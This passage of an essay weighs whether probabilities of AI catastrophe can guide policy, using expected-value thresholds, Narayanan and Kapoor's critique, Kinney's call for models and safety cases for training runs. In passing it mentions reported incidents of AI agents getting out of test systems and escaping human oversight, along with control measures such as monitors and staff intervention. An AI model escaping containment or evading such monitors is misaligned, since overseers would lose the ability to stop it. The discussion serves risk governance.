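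They disagree only about measures that cost between $100 billion and $25 trillion, so they don't need to settle the probability to decide on anything cheaper or more expensive. Similarly, a government whose range is 0.1%–25% doesn't have to pick a number before it buys the $50 billion measure, because the measure is worth buying at every probability in the range. Elga's objection doesn't apply to that choice, since it concerns bets that look good at one end of the range and bad at the other.

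The assumed reduction of a tenth is also a guess, and it matters as much as the probability. If the $50 billion measure cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 5%, and the two people would disagree about whether to fund it. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will often also disagree about which measures work. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control may expect a modest amount of testing to remove most of the danger, while someone who thinks control is nearly impossible may expect the same testing to achieve nothing. The second person would give the higher probability of catastrophe but might still be less willing to pay for the tests.

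People who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe can more easily agree on a measure that has other benefits. Suppose better computer security at AI companies costs $50 billion and prevents $45 billion of ordinary crime. Its net cost is $5 billion, so it is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.005%. If it prevented $50 billion of crime, it would pay for itself even if AI catastrophe were impossible.

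### Very large losses

The formula also shows why people worry that any positive probability of a vast loss would justify any cost, since the probability needed to justify a measure falls as the loss grows. If someone multiplies the $1,000 trillion loss by a million to include everyone who might ever live, the $1 trillion measure is worth its cost at any risk above one in 100 million. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify the measure.

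*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the losses don't have to be infinite to have drastic implications. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to base such a decision on numbers that no method supports.

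Kinney thinks that if people could tell possible harms from impossible ones, they should be willing to make very large sacrifices to prevent extremely improbable disasters. He doubts that they can, so he thinks the best response for longtermists is probably to set an upper limit on how bad a harm can be and a lower limit on the sacrifice a precaution requires.

A measure can also do harm, which is another reason for restraint. Banning a type of AI in one country might prevent a catastrophe, or might lead to one by shifting the work to a country that takes less care. When the probabilities of these two outcomes are around one in a billion, nobody can say which is larger, so multiplying them by an enormous loss doesn't help anyone decide whether to impose the ban. When they are around one in ten, people may have some evidence about which is larger. Engineers would act on a one in 10,000 chance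 that a critical part of a nuclear power station will fail, but they know roughly what will happen if they replace the part.

### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than a person spending her own money, who can act on a hunch. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to justify it to the public, using an explanation from the forecaster. This matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall mostly on a few people. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, which would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on them.

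Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers help policymakers even as a signal of concern. They suspect that experts express vague fears as exact-looking numbers, from which policymakers then take only a general sense of worry. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist whose estimate was about a thousandth of that.

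They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to get better at responding to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader was happy with policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

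The reply seems right about the estimate. Suppose a government accepts the formula above and thinks a $1 trillion measure would cut the risk by a tenth. It can reject the measure only if it thinks the risk is below 1%. Doing nothing therefore depends on a judgement about the probability, even if the government never states it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that the two sides don't have the same duty to explain themselves. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, a principle about the use of power that doesn't depend on any probability. But the people a dangerous AI system might harm haven't agreed to the risk either, so they can reasonably ask the company imposing it for its reasons too. The principle favors leaving the company unrestricted only if we assume that building the system affects nobody else's freedom.

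A government can justify a policy with reasons the public can examine, without giving a probability of catastrophe. After the incidents of 2026, for example, it could require AI companies to keep test systems off the internet and cite published reports of agents that got out. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% could check those reports and agree with the rule. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be harder to justify, because its supporters would have to defend the later steps in the chain leading to catastrophe, for which there are no such reports.

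### Models instead of forecasts

Kinney recommends that effective altruists fund less forecasting and more modelling. In his view, anyone who suspects that a complex system could end in catastrophe should build a model of it, compare the model with data, refine it, and use it to calculate increasingly reliable probabilities. He says research on whether P equals NP could also be worth funding, though he acknowledges that the resulting algorithms could create security risks.

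The advice to build models is good, and people have already begun to follow it for narrower harms such as cybercrime. But he draws too sharp a line between models and forecasts. The cybercrime models still depend on experts to judge how test scores translate into damage. Researchers also need forecasts to test a model, since they test it by comparing its predictions with what happens. Rival camps that state in advance which precursors they expect are doing some modeling and some forecasting.

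Models also take time to build and test. A company that has to decide this month whether to continue training a system needs a way to judge the evidence it already has, because it can't wait for a tested model of how societies respond to losing control of AI.

### What official and company documents ask for

No major official document calls on companies to estimate a single probability of AI catastrophe. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from their most capable models, including loss of control, but they may express the estimate in words, as a grade such as "moderate", or in numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one process for assessing risks under both the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI. The process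 covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get round human oversight.

Grades are easier to defend than exact numbers, but they hide disagreements. Two assessors could both write "low" when one means 0.1% and the other, like Khan, means 15%. If the grade decides whether a company may release a system, someone has to define the upper limit of "low", and sceptics will want a reason for that limit.

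The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence for governments and doesn't set requirements for companies. It describes how experts disagree about loss of control without settling on a probability.

One alternative to a single number is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous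 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI systems behave in new ways as they become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development to the next.

In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the system can't reach the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Engineers can test each claim, and critics can dispute any of them without first agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. A safety case meets much of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons if the company lets outsiders read it.

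Safety cases still need probabilities, because "acceptably safe" implies a limit on the risk. Suppose a regulator accepts a one in 10,000 chance that a training run ends in a serious loss of control. If companies carry out a thousand such runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one serious loss of control is about 10%. A reviewer who approves each run separately would not see that combined risk. Somebody has to add up the risks, which requires a number for each run, even if it is only an upper limit.
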